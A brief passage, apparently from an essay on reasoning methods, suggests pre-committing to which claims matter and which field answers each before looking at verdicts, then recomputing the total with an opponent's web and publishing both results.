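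Something similar would help with the web. People could write down which claims matter, and which field should answer each, before looking up any verdicts, so that they have less chance to steer the result. They could then recalculate the total with the same verdicts and a web drawn by someone who disagrees with them, and publish both totals.
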